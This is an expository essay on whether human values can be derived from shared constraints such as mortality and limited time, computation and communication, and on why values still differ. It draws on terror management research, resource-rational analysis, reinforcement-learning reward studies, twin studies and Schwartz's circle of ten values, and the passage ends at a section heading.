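# Whether human values can be derived from human constraints, and the problem of value diversity

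## What it means to derive values from constraints

Human values are goals and standards, such as honesty, security and loyalty to kin, that people treat as important across many situations and use to judge and choose. Some accounts of where values come from start with the limits people live under. Everyone dies, everyone thinks with a single brain of fixed capacity, and hardly anyone survives long without help from others. If these limits push people towards some goals and away from others, it should be possible to derive values from them. But people who share these limits still disagree about values, both between cultures and within a single family.

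A convenient test case is whether mortality makes people value their children's future. Wisman and Goldenberg (2005), in *From the Grave to the Cradle*, tested a related claim, that thinking about death makes people want more children. They had 76 students in Amsterdam write about either their own death or watching television, and then asked how many children they would like. Men who wrote about television wanted 2.00 on average, and men who wrote about death wanted 2.78. Women wanted 2.53 and 2.30 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wisman and Goldenberg suspected that many of the women expected that having children would mean giving up a career, which is another way of making a life count. In a later experiment that first presented children and a career as compatible, women also wanted more children after being reminded of death.

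These results call for caution. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of between 643 and 825 studies of death reminders, concluded that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies are too small to detect them reliably and many individual findings may be spurious. It advises anyone repeating the experiments to assume a fairly weak effect, a correlation of .18. Even if the results hold, wanting a child is different from caring how the child's life goes after one's own death.

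In *The Afterlife*, the moral philosopher Scheffler (2012) imagines a woman who knows that she will live a normal lifespan and that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after she dies. He thinks few people in her place would be indifferent just because they would not live to see it. He expects they would be horrified for the people they love, and suspects they would also lose heart in projects such as cancer research, whose benefits are far in the future. He concedes that nobody can verify such conjectures. In *Death, afterlife, justice and value*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he traces much of the pressure to form values at all to the shortness of life, since people with little time have to consider what is worth doing with it. If he is right, mortality helps explain why people have values, but not yet why one person gives the time to children and another to cancer research.

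### Values, constraints and three aims

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life. He describes values as beliefs linked to feeling. According to Schwartz (2022), they concern desirable goals, serve as standards, and apply beyond any particular action or situation. This last feature distinguishes a value from an attitude toward one thing.

A value is also more than a drive. Kluckhohn (1958), in *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, reserved the word for lasting standards that can conflict with what a person wants at the moment. On this view, a religious fast is good evidence of a value, and the hunger felt during it is only a drive. It is easy to derive hunger from the body's need for food, but much harder to derive a standard for when not to eat.

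Scheffler also distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it valuable. Someone can believe that chess deserves a lifetime of study without spending any time on it. A person who values chess is also open to feelings about it, experiences those feelings as deserved, and treats facts about chess as reasons to act.

People also rank their values. A value priority is the importance that a person or group gives one value relative to others. A constraint is a biological, cognitive or social limit or requirement that people must work within. A shared constraint, such as mortality, applies to nearly all humans. A local constraint, such as a climate, a way of farming or a kinship system, applies only in some places or groups. The conflict between children and a career is local, since it arises where women can have careers and still do most of the child care.

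A derivation is an argument from constraints to values, and people who offer one may be trying to do any of three things.

People who derive values from constraints may want to explain why people hold the values they do. To do that, they need to show how a constraint produces a value, and to give grounds for thinking that people under a different constraint would have valued something else. An account that would fit any set of values doesn't explain why people hold the ones they do. Terror management theory, the psychological theory behind the Amsterdam experiments, comes close to being such an account. It holds that people manage the fear of death by living up to the standards of their culture, and children, careers and patriotism can all serve that purpose. In a second experiment, the men again tended to want more children after thinking about death, while the women gave a warmer rating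 to an essay praising the Netherlands. Wisman and Goldenberg interpret both responses as defences against the same fear. They may well be right, but the interpretation is much more informative if one can predict who will respond in which way, as they tried to do in their work on career ambition.

A separate aim is to predict the values of people not yet studied, or how values will shift when conditions change. A prediction succeeds if it is more accurate than guessing the average. It doesn't require an explanation, since a pollster might forecast people's priorities fairly well from age and country alone without knowing why the forecast works.

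The third aim is to justify certain values by showing that people ought to hold them. A justification succeeds if it gives someone who does not already hold a value a good reason to adopt it.

### The is-ought gap

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts alone do not entail claims about what ought to be, a problem known as the is-ought gap. For example, someone can accept that all people die, that children usually outlive their parents, and that people who think about death tend to care more about their children, yet deny without contradiction that people ought to care about their children's future. The conclusion follows if one adds the premise that people ought to care about whatever outlasts them, but that premise is itself an "ought", and the facts about death do not justify it.

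The gap is a problem only for the third aim. "People value their children's future because they die" is about values, but it is still a statement of fact that can be true or false. A historian can explain why gentlemen once valued honour enough to duel over it, and even predict which of them would duel, without recommending duels.

Kluckhohn believed that every culture has some prohibition of incest, some idea of unjustifiable killing and some demand for truthfulness. He granted that a philosopher may still ask why a value should be binding just because nearly everyone accepts it. He answered by putting the burden of proof on those who deny that universal values rest on something necessary or fitting in human life. This doesn't show that such values are binding, since causes common to all people could also produce a universal prejudice.

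He also quoted the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who tried to close the gap between facts and values by treating judgments of value as judgments of fact about what satisfies or annoys sentient creatures. Thorndike then had to ask whose satisfactions count and how much, and those look like questions of value again. Facts can still show which means serve a given end, and can discredit a value system that rests on false beliefs about nature.

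### Three kinds of diversity

People can differ in what they value, or in what they treat as a moral matter. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) describes comparisons of Americans with Indians and Brazilians. People in India and Brazil treated purity and loyalty to one's group as moral concerns, and moralised conduct that Westerners tend to regard as convention or personal choice.

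They can also rank the same values differently. Bentahila and colleagues discuss another comparison, in which participants from South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than participants from North America and Western Europe. Its researchers describe moral principles as sliders on an equaliser, which each society sets at its own levels. This kind of difference is not sharply separate from a difference in which values people hold. Purity appears in both examples, and a value given very little weight is hard to distinguish from one that is absent.

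Finally, people may agree on a value and its importance but apply it differently. Kluckhohn held that the idea of unjustifiable killing is universal, but cultures vary a good deal in which killings they forbid and permit. One code might excuse a killing in a feud that another would punish as murder. Kluckhohn noted that people have fought deadly quarrels over such differences, which can look minor.

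### Why a constant cannot explain a difference

Any derivation of values from shared constraints has to account for the diversity of human values. Turchin and Denkenberger report in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* that one of the researcher Kaj Sotala's tests for a good theory of value is that it must be compatible with individual variation.

1. Suppose that a person's values depend on shared constraints and on nothing else, and that the constraints fix those values completely.
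2. Ana and Ben live under the same shared constraints.
3. Ana and Ben must therefore have the same values.
4. They do not.

Fire investigators reason in the same way. Every house fire needs oxygen, so they don't cite oxygen to explain why one house burned down and the house next door did not. Oxygen is still part of the full explanation of the fire, and a shared constraint may likewise be part of the full explanation of a value. The argument shows only that a shared constraint can't by itself explain why values differ. There are four ways to respond to it.

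One response to value diversity is to doubt that the differences are deep. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries. Values concerning autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high almost everywhere. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture. This is strong evidence against the idea that each culture sets its own priorities from scratch, but weaker evidence that people agree, because countries with similar averages can contain individuals who differ sharply. Two people who both rate honesty highly may also disagree about whether to tell a dying man the truth.

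Another response is that constraints differ locally, so Ana and Ben were never in the same position. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, uses grasshoppers as a model. In many species, grasshoppers grow green bodies on grass and dark ones on burnt ground, and the offspring of dark parents turn green if moved to a field. The insects can all change colour, and the ground accounts for the difference between them.

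Nettle applies the model to human ideals of beauty. People tend to find larger bodies attractive where food is prone to run short, while affluent Western populations prefer thinner ones. He suggests that a shared psychological mechanism responds to signs of scarcity, because fat is a reserve against hunger. As this predicts, an experiment with male students found that hungry students preferred heavier bodies than students who had just eaten. However, a preference that changes after a meal is quite different from a lasting standard of beauty, and local conditions cannot explain differences between people who live in similar conditions.

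### Several solutions to one problem

The constraints may instead allow more than one set of values, with history determining which one people hold. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Kluckhohn used clothes as an example. A Japanese kimono, a desert Arab's robes and the huipil worn in Oaxaca, Mexico, protect against the weather and preserve modesty about equally well. Those two requirements explain why people wear clothes like these, but which ones they wear depends on accidents of history. The philosopher David Wong similarly argues that human nature permits several sound moralities.

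The logic can be modeled as a small game. Ana and Ben each need one day of rest a week, and a day off is worth having only if they take it together. Each chooses Friday or Sunday, and both score 1 if they choose the same day and 0 otherwise.

| | Ben rests on Friday | Ben rests on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana rests on Friday** | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| **Ana rests on Sunday** | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

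An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. If both players rest on Friday, a player who switches alone to Sunday drops from 1 to 0, so resting on Friday is an equilibrium. Resting on Sunday is another, for the same reason. If they rest on different days, either could gain by switching, so that is not an equilibrium. The players, their needs and the scores are the same in both equilibria, and none of them favours one day over the other.

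When the game has many players, the outcome depends on history. If people in a town meet neighbours at random and 60 per cent rest on Friday, resting on Friday earns 0.6 on average and resting on Sunday earns 0.4, so people switch to Friday until everyone rests that day. A second town that starts with 40 per cent on Friday moves to Sunday instead. (At exactly 50 per cent nobody gains by changing, which makes a third equilibrium, but one person switching is enough to upset it.) A visitor who knew only the scores could predict that each town would settle on a common day, but not which day.

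The process also does not guarantee a good result. Suppose a shared Friday is worth 2 to each person and a shared Sunday is worth 1. In a town that already keeps Sunday, anyone who switches to Friday alone drops from 1 to 0, so the town stays with the worse day. The stability of a practice is therefore a poor argument that people ought to keep it.

The game also produces only conventions, such as two towns' different rest days, and not values. A rest day becomes a value when people resent those who do business on it, feel that the resentment is deserved, and would keep the day even if doing so left them somewhat worse off. The scores in the game do not explain how a convention comes to matter to people in this way.

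The remaining response is that people differ in something besides constraints and history, usually taken to be conscious experience. Ana may find solitude restful while Ben finds it miserable, and each may build a life around that difference. But their experiences may differ because their brains or upbringings do, in which case experience is not the original source of the difference between them.

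It is also hard to infer what people want from what they do. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a proof by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, because it depends on both the goals and how well the person plans. A man who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and his moves would be the same either way. Telling the two cases apart requires a further assumption. Armstrong suggested treating regret as a sign of what people really want. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that regret would reveal nothing about the goals of a person who regretted every choice.

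## From limited time, computation and communication to human thinking

People have limited lifespans, one brain each to think with, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's head. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that these three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human intelligence. He asks how a creature with these limits could solve everyday problems well. He doesn't claim to derive human values from the limits, but if they explain so much about how people think, they might also explain some of what people want.

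### Three limits and what follows from them

People have little time to learn. Even someone who did nothing else would have less than a million hours of experience to learn from, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not live long enough to see them all. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what one person would say by talking without a break for 5,000 years. To learn from so much less, people need inductive bias, which is computer scientists' term for anything besides the data that influences what a learner concludes. A newborn gazelle can run almost at once because it hardly has to learn how. Griffiths suggests that evolution similarly tunes people's initial biases over many generations, so that each person can learn quickly from a few examples.

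Computer scientists who are short of time can often add more computers, but people can't add more brain, so they break problems into subgoals and rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Researchers with a great deal of computing power have found the shortest solution from every starting position, and it never takes more than 20 moves. But these solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and using them means looking them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. They need around 50 moves, but the whole method fits in a short booklet. With enough computation, a solver could skip the stages and plan all the way to the end. Griffiths thinks experts at the board game Go have found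 some of the moves of AI systems alien because they looked for subgoals that weren't there.

The limit on communication makes the other two worse. If people could copy memories from one brain to another, a person eaten by a tiger could already have passed on what she had learned about tigers. Griffiths sees language, teaching and writing as ways to approximate such copying. A good teacher, for instance, gives a learner with little time well-chosen examples. People can then build on what earlier generations learned, which researchers call cumulative culture.

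He also sketches how a population might solve a problem that is too large for any one member. Each person holds one hypothesis about the world. Members of each new generation are more likely to choose to learn from people whose hypotheses have explained the evidence well. After many generations, the mix of hypotheses in the population comes close to the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who had seen all the evidence, although no person has.

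### Choosing how much to think

Psychologists tend to find people error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve with so little computation. Griffiths thinks both are right, and that the same limits explain both observations. His formal tool is rational metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In rational metareasoning the agent first chooses a computation *c*, and the best one is whichever makes this quantity largest:

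> max over *a* of E[*u*(*x*)] − cost(*c*)

- *c* is a way of thinking about the decision, such as studying a map, recalling what happened last time, or not thinking at all.
- *x* is an outcome, and *u*(*x*) is its utility.
- E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is after doing *c*.
- "max over *a*" means that the agent then takes the action *a* with the highest average.
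- cost(*c*) is the time and effort that the thinking uses up, in the same units as utility.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two restaurants. The familiar one is worth 6 to her. The new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, so it is worth 5 on average, and if she doesn't think any further she should go to the familiar one. Reading reviews would tell her which kind of place the new one is. Half the time she would go there and get 10, and half the time she would stay with the familiar one and get 6, for an average of 8. The reviews are therefore worth reading if the time and effort take away less than 2. If she is hungry and reading would take away 3, she does best to go straight to the familiar restaurant, even though there is a 50 per cent chance that the new one is better. Someone who ignored the time and effort of thinking might see her choice as lazy.

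Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a method for studying the mind. A mind is resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time, information and computation. A researcher first describes what a mental ability is for, then proposes which mental operations people have available and how much time and effort each takes, and works out which procedure would best balance accuracy and effort. Finally, the researcher compares this procedure with how people behave in experiments and revises the assumptions where the two differ.

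One of Lieder and Griffiths's examples is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who hopes to win at least $5 may take the second one without looking at the other five, because all its payoffs are above $5. Economists have shown that this is the best procedure available for certain problems in which information is costly. Lieder and Griffiths think people get such procedures mostly from evolution, childhood development and learning, not by solving equations. They say it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal. Moral psychologists have since extended the approach to ethics in resource-rational contractualism, which treats moral rules as shortcuts to agreement.

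The limits enter the formula through *c* and its cost, but they don't determine *u*. Lieder and Griffiths define the ideal mind for a given brain as the one that does best over a whole lifetime, as measured by a utility function over life histories that they take as given. Suppose Ben has the same brain, appetite and free time as Ana, but he is a vegetarian and the familiar restaurant is a steakhouse, worth 0 to him. He should go to the new restaurant without reading the reviews, because nothing in them could lead him to a better dinner. So he and Ana should eat at different restaurants and put different amounts of thought into the choice, although they face the same limits.

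Lieder and Griffiths treat the cost of thinking as an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention, so even this cost depends partly on what the person wants. An hour of reading reviews has a higher opportunity cost for someone with a sick child at home than for someone waiting for a train. The limits therefore shape how people pursue their goals, but they underdetermine the goals because they are compatible with many different ones.

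### Whether a limit can produce a goal

Limits may sometimes supply goals. Griffiths points to a likely example in the curiosity of the young. People often have to choose between exploring, which may teach them something useful, and exploiting, which means doing what they already know works. Information is worth more to someone who will have more chances to use it, so Griffiths expects people to explore less as they age. Other researchers have used this idea to understand childhood, but Griffiths does not test it in the article.

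Ana's restaurants show why. Suppose there are no reviews, so she can only judge the new place by eating there. If she has one dinner left in town, she should choose the familiar place, which is worth 6, over the new one, which is worth 5 on average. If she has two, trying the new place first gives her an average of 5 tonight and 8 tomorrow, when she can go to whichever is better. The total is 13, against 12 for two familiar dinners. With ten dinners left, trying the new place first gives her an average total of 77, against 60 for always eating at the familiar one.

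However, Ana explores only because she wants good dinners. Someone who values novelty would try the new place even if it could not improve any later meal. To derive curiosity as a value, one would have to show that a limited agent does better if it wants novelty for its own sake.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) showed something close to this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. They wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the obvious approach of rewarding it for eating worked poorly because it could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When the worm was further away than that, the bird saw no reward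 in any direction and wandered at random.

They then gave the bird an extra reward for doing things it had not done recently in the same place. This made it search the corridors systematically, and it ate many more worms. At some planning depths, the curious bird did at least as well as an ordinary bird that could plan two steps further. The novelty reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, and it didn't help one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

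In another version, the bird could plan very far ahead but could not see a worm until it was standing on it. A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward Sorg and colleagues found weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the bird ate about 75 worms in every 1,000 steps.

This is a good derivation of a goal from a limit, because it predicts that an agent without the limit would have no use for the goal. But the novelty reward is best only for getting the most worms, an aim the experimenters chose. If they had wanted the bird to stay in one corridor, the same limit on planning would have given them no reason to make it curious.

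In animals, natural selection takes the place of the experimenters. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, modelled this with an agent that needed food and water. Only eating added to its fitness, a score standing for reproductive success, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tested 3,240 ways of rewarding it. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone rewarded eating and also penalized thirst itself, and a fairly small penalty worked best. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but lowered its fitness.

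So evolution may well have made people curious because they can't plan very far ahead, much as it made them dislike thirst. The limits would then partly explain a human goal. The rest of the explanation is reproductive success, which natural selection favours and which is not a limit on thinking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues more generally that machines get their rewards from an engineer and animals get theirs from evolution, so a theory of goals has to include a theory of how evolution produces them.

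Curiosity also shows how a limit can explain a difference between people. Everyone's time is limited, but a 20-year-old usually has much more left than an 80-year-old, which could explain why the 20-year-old wants to see the world while the 80-year-old would rather see old friends. It could not explain why two 20-year-olds with the same prospects differ, which would take some other difference between them, perhaps in how far ahead they tend to plan.

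Griffiths remarks that all vertebrates share the three limits. This doesn't weaken his own argument, which compares people with machines. Engineers can give a machine more data or more processors, and can copy what it has learned straight into another machine, so the limits do distinguish people from machines. But a trout also dies, has one brain and cannot copy its experience into another trout, and it has no standards of honesty or fairness. The limits therefore can't by themselves explain why people have such standards and trout don't. They would have to work together with something that people have and trout lack. The same is true of language, which people developed in response to limited communication and trout did not. Curiosity is easier to derive from the limits, but it is probably not a distinctively human value.

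### How people with the same values can disagree

Limits on thinking could also produce moral disagreement among people who share basic values, because working out what those values require can take more computation than anyone has. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad depends on how its ingredients combine, the only sure way to find the best one is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second. Stenseke argues that most problems posed by the major moral theories are similarly unmanageable to solve exactly. People therefore have to approximate, and they may do so in different ways.

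*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models this mathematically. It represents a moral situation as a network of people or groups who affect one another, with a welfare function that scores how well things are going at each moment. The true value of an action is the sum of these scores over all future time, with later moments counting for less. Nobody can calculate that sum in full, so an agent has to simplify by limiting breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of people or groups the agent tracks, plus the number of connections between them. Depth is the number of steps into the future that the agent works through.

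Breadth and depth both use up a fixed budget of time, memory and attention. In the cost formula that Kanwal and colleagues adopt, following a wide network for many steps uses a lot of this budget because the agent has to update every part of the network at every step. In the simplest version, the cost is the breadth of the network multiplied by one more than the depth, which is the number of steps. An agent with a budget of 60 could then follow a network of breadth 5 for 11 steps, or one of breadth 20 for only 2 steps. A person who tries to consider everyone will therefore not think many steps ahead about the consequences for any of them. Kanwal and colleagues measure the harm done by such simplifications as regret, which is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action the agent chose.

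Their worked example is about content moderation on a social network with five accounts. Two belong to extremists and two to moderates, and the fifth is a connector, the only link between the two pairs. Polarised views spread along the connections. Sanctioning an account makes it less polarised at once but also causes resentment, which fades slowly and spreads. The welfare function gives lower scores when accounts are more polarised and when connected accounts disagree. Kanwal and colleagues compared three policies, and the numbers closest to zero are the best:

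| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 steps | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| Infinitely far | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

Suppose Ana looks two steps ahead and Ben looks ten. Ana wants to sanction the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarised views from reaching the moderates. Ben sees that the connector's resentment will later spread to everyone, so he wants to sanction only the extremists. Ben's policy is better over the infinite future, and Ana's regret is about 0.32. They disagree about what to do even though they share a welfare function and correct beliefs about how the network behaves.

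Too little breadth can lead to the same mistake. A moderator who puts the two extremists and the connector into a single category of troublemakers has to treat all three alike, so she can't choose the best policy however far ahead she looks. Her regret is also about 0.32. If she had grouped only the extremists together, she could still have chosen the best policy.

Kanwal and colleagues conclude that persistent moral disagreement need not mean that people have different values, and the example shows that this is possible. It would explain some cases where people agree on a value but apply it differently. People like Ana and Ben should come to agree once they have more time to think, which suggests a way to recognise such cases. But whether much real disagreement is of this kind is an empirical question that a simulation of five accounts can't settle.

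The model also takes the welfare function as given. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, and they accept that people may also disagree about welfare. The welfare function in their example gives no weight to whether sanctions are fair to the people sanctioned. Suppose a third moderator, Carla, thinks that silencing anyone is bad in itself and deducts 0.4 for every account under sanction. Over the infinite future, sanctioning the extremists then scores −1.434 and sanctioning nobody still scores −1.348, so she would sanction nobody. Carla and Ben would still disagree even if they both had unlimited computing power.

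Kanwal and colleagues also treat moral theories as strategies suited to different circumstances, which raises a similar problem. They say utilitarians consider many people and add up everyone's welfare, while contractualists consider fewer people in more depth and choose whatever is best for the person who does worst. They call these descriptions caricatures, but adding up welfare and looking at whoever does worst are different goals, not just different ways of saving effort. If one policy gives two people welfare of 10 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the utilitarian prefers the first and the contractualist the second, and further calculation won't change either preference.

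### What the genome can specify

If limits on thinking don't supply the utility function, genes are another possible source. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Turner (2022) argues that the genome can't write most values directly into the brain. If it could, one might expect everyone to have much the same values, since people share most of their genes. Turner, an AI safety researcher, came to the question through a similar problem with machines. A programmer who wants an AI system to value trees can't tell before training which parts of the system will come to represent trees.

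The genome has a similar limitation. People learn the concept of death after birth, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person. Genes lay down the brain's basic wiring before this learning happens, so they can't specify a circuit that detects the thought of death and responds with fear. Turner thinks the same is true of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status.

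Genes can, however, use signals that always arrive at the same place. A circuit connected to the nerve cells of the eye could trigger a reward in response to the rough shape of a baby's face. Turner infers that the genome specifies fairly simple rewards and a powerful learning system, and that most values develop from the two together.

Turner considers the objection that everyone's brain might store the concept of a person in roughly the same place, where a genetically specified circuit could detect it. He thinks there is probably no such circuit, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit tied to the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, and they would not develop any concern for other people that depended on the circuit. He eventually put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3 per cent.

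Some readers of Turner's essay thought he had underestimated what genes can do indirectly. Animals had systems for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had large brains, and the learning brain receives signals from these systems through the body. Seeing a stranger with a weapon triggers an old fear response, and the brain learns to predict and avoid that state, which attaches a learned concept to an inherited goal. Another reader pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large object that moves nearby, which is nearly always its parent, and later learns to recognise the parent in detail. The mechanism is so crude that a chick can become attached to a human or even a glider. Turner replied that all such cases begin with something the senses detect directly, which his argument allows, so much of the dispute seems to be about what counts as direct.

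The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected more strongly in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He says the genome never has to locate anything in a finished brain. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants whose results work better become more common. He argues that if genes had to inspect the result to specify a complex adaptation, they could not have produced a heart or a spine either.

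But a heart doesn't have to connect to an idea that its owner has yet to learn, which is the difficulty Turner raised. Quintin Pope, who developed a theory of values with Turner, gave a similar answer in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*. He compared the argument to using chemistry to work out what can happen inside a cell, which narrows down how cells work when we already know that they do.

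Miller's evidence from genetics is harder to dismiss. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* (2022) explains that if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are probably responsible, while growing up together makes both kinds of twin more alike. Miller cites a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, usually with a negligible effect of the shared family environment. He reports that moral, political and religious values are moderately heritable too. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) looked at DNA directly. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, they found that a genetic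 score for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, was related to people's priorities across the whole range of values they measured.

These findings don't refute Turner, because heritability describes differences between people and doesn't show how anyone's values develop. Nearly everyone has two legs for genetic reasons, yet the number of legs has a heritability close to zero, because accidents cause most of the exceptions. Conversely, genes can influence a value without specifying it. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that people inherit somewhat different reward systems and gradually find ideas and ways of living that suit them. A child who would find authoritarian politics appealing may not come across it until adulthood. This would explain why the heritability of many traits rises with age, which Miller had taken as evidence against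 Turner and Pope. Byrnes said he did not know what inherited reward would incline someone towards authoritarianism. Pope guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

Turner and Miller give different reasons to expect value diversity. If Turner is right, people with the same simple rewards can end up with different values because they learn in different surroundings. Even basic perception can vary this way. One of Turner's readers cited a 1960s comparison of 16 societies that used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly experienced the illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings causes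 the difference.

Miller's evidence helps most in explaining why siblings raised together can grow up with different values. Their shared surroundings can't explain the differences, but genes can help explain them, since siblings other than identical twins differ genetically. The evidence helps much less with differences between cultures. Most twin studies compare people within one country, so a value that nearly everyone there has learned from the culture adds almost nothing to the differences the studies measure. Similarly, height is highly heritable among well-fed people, but one country's people may still be taller than another's because they had more to eat as children.

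## Schwartz's derivation of ten values from three requirements of human life

Schwartz starts from what people need to stay alive and live together. This gives him a source for their goals, which a derivation that starts from how people think doesn't provide. Schwartz and Bilsky (1987) argued in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* that every person and society has to cope with three requirements. Individuals have biological needs, people who deal with one another have to coordinate, and groups have to function and survive. To meet these requirements together, people have to talk about them, so they turn them into named goals such as obedience or freedom. A need becomes a value only when people hold it as a conscious goal.

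The 1987 list had eight broad types of value. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz expanded it to ten. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, traces each type to one or more of the requirements:

| Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group survival |
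| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Coordination, group survival |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Biological needs |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biological needs, coordination |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Biological needs, group survival |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
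| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Group survival |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break social norms | Coordination, group survival |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | All three |

The derivation of conformity is one of the clearest. People who live together often want to do things that would hurt someone, such as hitting a neighbour who has insulted them. If everyone acted on these impulses, people would find it hard to deal with one another and their group might break up. So they need restraint from each other, and they come to praise it under names like politeness, obedience and self-discipline.

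A group may need its members to restrain themselves, but it doesn't follow that they will value restraint, since they might hold back only because they fear punishment. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) argue that a group doesn't have to watch its members all the time if they have made a value their own. Parents and leaders therefore try to instil the values that help the group survive, through example, reward and explicit teaching. This is a plausible account of how a group's need becomes a person's goal, but it assumes that parents mostly teach what the group needs. As the example of the two rest days showed, a community can also keep a practice that serves it badly.

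Schwartz derives self-direction from people's need for mastery and from the need for some autonomy and independence, which he thinks dealing with others requires. For example, a hunting partner who needed constant instructions would not be much help. The goal of self-direction is to think and act for oneself, and people express it in values such as freedom, creativity and curiosity. This derivation is weaker than the one for conformity because a requirement of autonomy is already very close to the value of self-direction, so anyone who doubts that all people value independence will probably also doubt that they all require it.

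Both values come partly from the need to coordinate, but they can conflict. If Ana's parents expect her to join the family firm and she wants to be a sculptor, she can't fully satisfy both.

### The circle of values

Schwartz builds such conflicts into the theory. He assumes that whatever people do to pursue one value also affects other values. Working late to win a promotion leaves less time for a sick friend, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, because both lead people to behave in ways that those close to them approve of. Often one act serves some values and harms others. Going to church, Schwartz's example in a chapter for the European Social Survey (2023), may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and stimulation.

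Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The order is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, then conformity and tradition, which share a segment, and security, which is next to power. Adjacent values share a motive. For example, power and achievement both involve social superiority, while security and power both involve controlling threats.

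Two broad conflicts run across the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. People can hold opposing values, but these conflicts limit which ones they can pursue in a single act. Schwartz notes that people pursue competing values at different times and in different settings. For example, a person can compete ruthlessly at work and be generous at home.

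The circle lets Schwartz make predictions that he couldn't make from a plain list. If people who hold one value tend to have a certain attitude, people who hold neighbouring values should tend to have it too, but less strongly, and those who hold opposite values should tend to lack it. Schwartz reports a study of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel that measured their readiness for social contact with Israeli Arabs. Readiness correlated .40 with universalism, .32 with self-direction and .12 with stimulation. Further round the circle, the correlation fell to .05 for power, −.31 for security and −.41 for tradition, then rose to −.19 for conformity and .13 for benevolence. Only achievement was slightly out of order.

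### The test in 44 countries

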